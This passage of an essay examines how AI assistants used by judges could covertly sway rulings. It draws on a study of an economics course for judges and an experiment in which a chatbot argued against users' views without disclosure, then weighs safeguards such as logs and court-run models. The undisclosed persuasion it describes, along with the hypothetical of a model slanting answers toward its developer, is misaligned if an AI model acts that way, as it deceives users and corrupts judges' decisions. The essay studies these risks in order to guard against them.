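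Almost half of federal judges, including many Democratic appointees, had attended the course by the early 1990s. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares how judges ruled before and after the course with how colleagues who attended in other years ruled over the same period. The course was often full and took judges in the order they applied, so they were less likely to have attended just as their views were already changing. After the course, appeals judges used more economic language and voted more often against agencies that regulate labour and the environment, and trial judges sent more defendants to prison.

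The study measures only short-run effects and cannot show how judges who never attended would have responded. It also does not show that the course made judges worse, since economics may have helped them see consequences they had missed. Ash and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges with this kind of training had fewer of their antitrust decisions appealed. That finding is also a reason for caution about the Pakistani trial, because training can change the direction of judges' rulings even as appeals fall.

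Judges knew who taught the course, and the *Washington Post* reported in 1980 that big corporations were paying for it. The organisers also invited liberal economists, but George Priest, a regular instructor, said they had to teach unfamiliar topics and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous."

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a particular economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

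The two studies are hard to compare because one measured judges' rulings and the other public opinion. But both suggest that people change their minds when they give a subject sustained attention. Hundreds of slightly favourable remarks about a developer, scattered through unrelated answers, therefore seem less dangerous than a judge spending an hour with the developer's chatbot to learn how AI agents work. That hour is more like what the judges experienced at the beachside hotel.

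That judge may also be easier to influence than the people in the chatbot experiment, who already had a view the chatbot argued against. Many judges have no settled opinion on whether a developer can predict what its agents will do. An experiment on one policy cannot rule out a larger covert effect on a technical question people have never considered. Telling judges who made the tool would help them discount an obvious sales pitch, but the judges on the economics course knew who was teaching them and still ruled differently afterwards.

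### Testing the safeguards

The main safeguard in current rules is the judge's duty to check what AI produces. This duty only partly passes the fast test, because software can draft an order in minutes and a clerk may need hours to check it. Chambers can refuse to issue anything unchecked, but then they lose some of the time the software saved. The duty mostly fails the persuasive test, because checking finds false statements, but a slanted answer can consist entirely of true ones.

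Conflict rules for clerks do not work for an AI assistant made by a party to the case if the whole courthouse uses it. When a clerk owns shares in the defendant, a colleague can take over, but the courthouse has no other AI assistant to substitute.

If a court ran a model on its own computers, the developer could not read judges' questions or change the model during a case, and the court could keep a copy so that a reviewer could repeat a question later. JudgeGPT was only a partial step towards this, because the judiciary helped design the tool but OpenAI's models wrote the answers. Even a model run entirely on the court's computers would keep any slant from its training, so judges should avoid using it when its developer is a party.

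If a court had contracts with several developers, a judge whose AI assistant was made by a party to a case could switch to another company's model for the length of that case. Switching would remove the tie to the party but not the errors that models from different companies share.

Keeping logs would let a later reviewer examine a judge's conversations with an AI assistant. This is technically easy, as JudgeGPT's platform stored the judges' conversations and the researchers could classify them. Deciding who may read the logs is harder, because a judge's questions reveal doubts about the case. The court could tell the parties which model the judge used but keep the conversations sealed unless a party gave another judge a good reason to open them. The court should keep the logs itself, because a developer that stored them could have a record of the judge's doubts about its defence in a case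 where it was the defendant.

Judges could also read both sides' arguments and write down a provisional decision before they consult AI. If their final ruling differed, they could find the AI's answer that changed their minds and check it especially carefully. The Pakistani trial suggests that judges can learn to work this way, because targeted training seems to have made them more likely to decide first and then ask JudgeGPT to write up the decision.

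Writing a provisional decision takes time, and a judge who has committed to a view on paper may be slower to abandon a bad one. The provisional decision also reveals only influence that comes after it is written, so the influence of the economics course would not show up if the judge had just come back from it and had already written the new view into the provisional decision.
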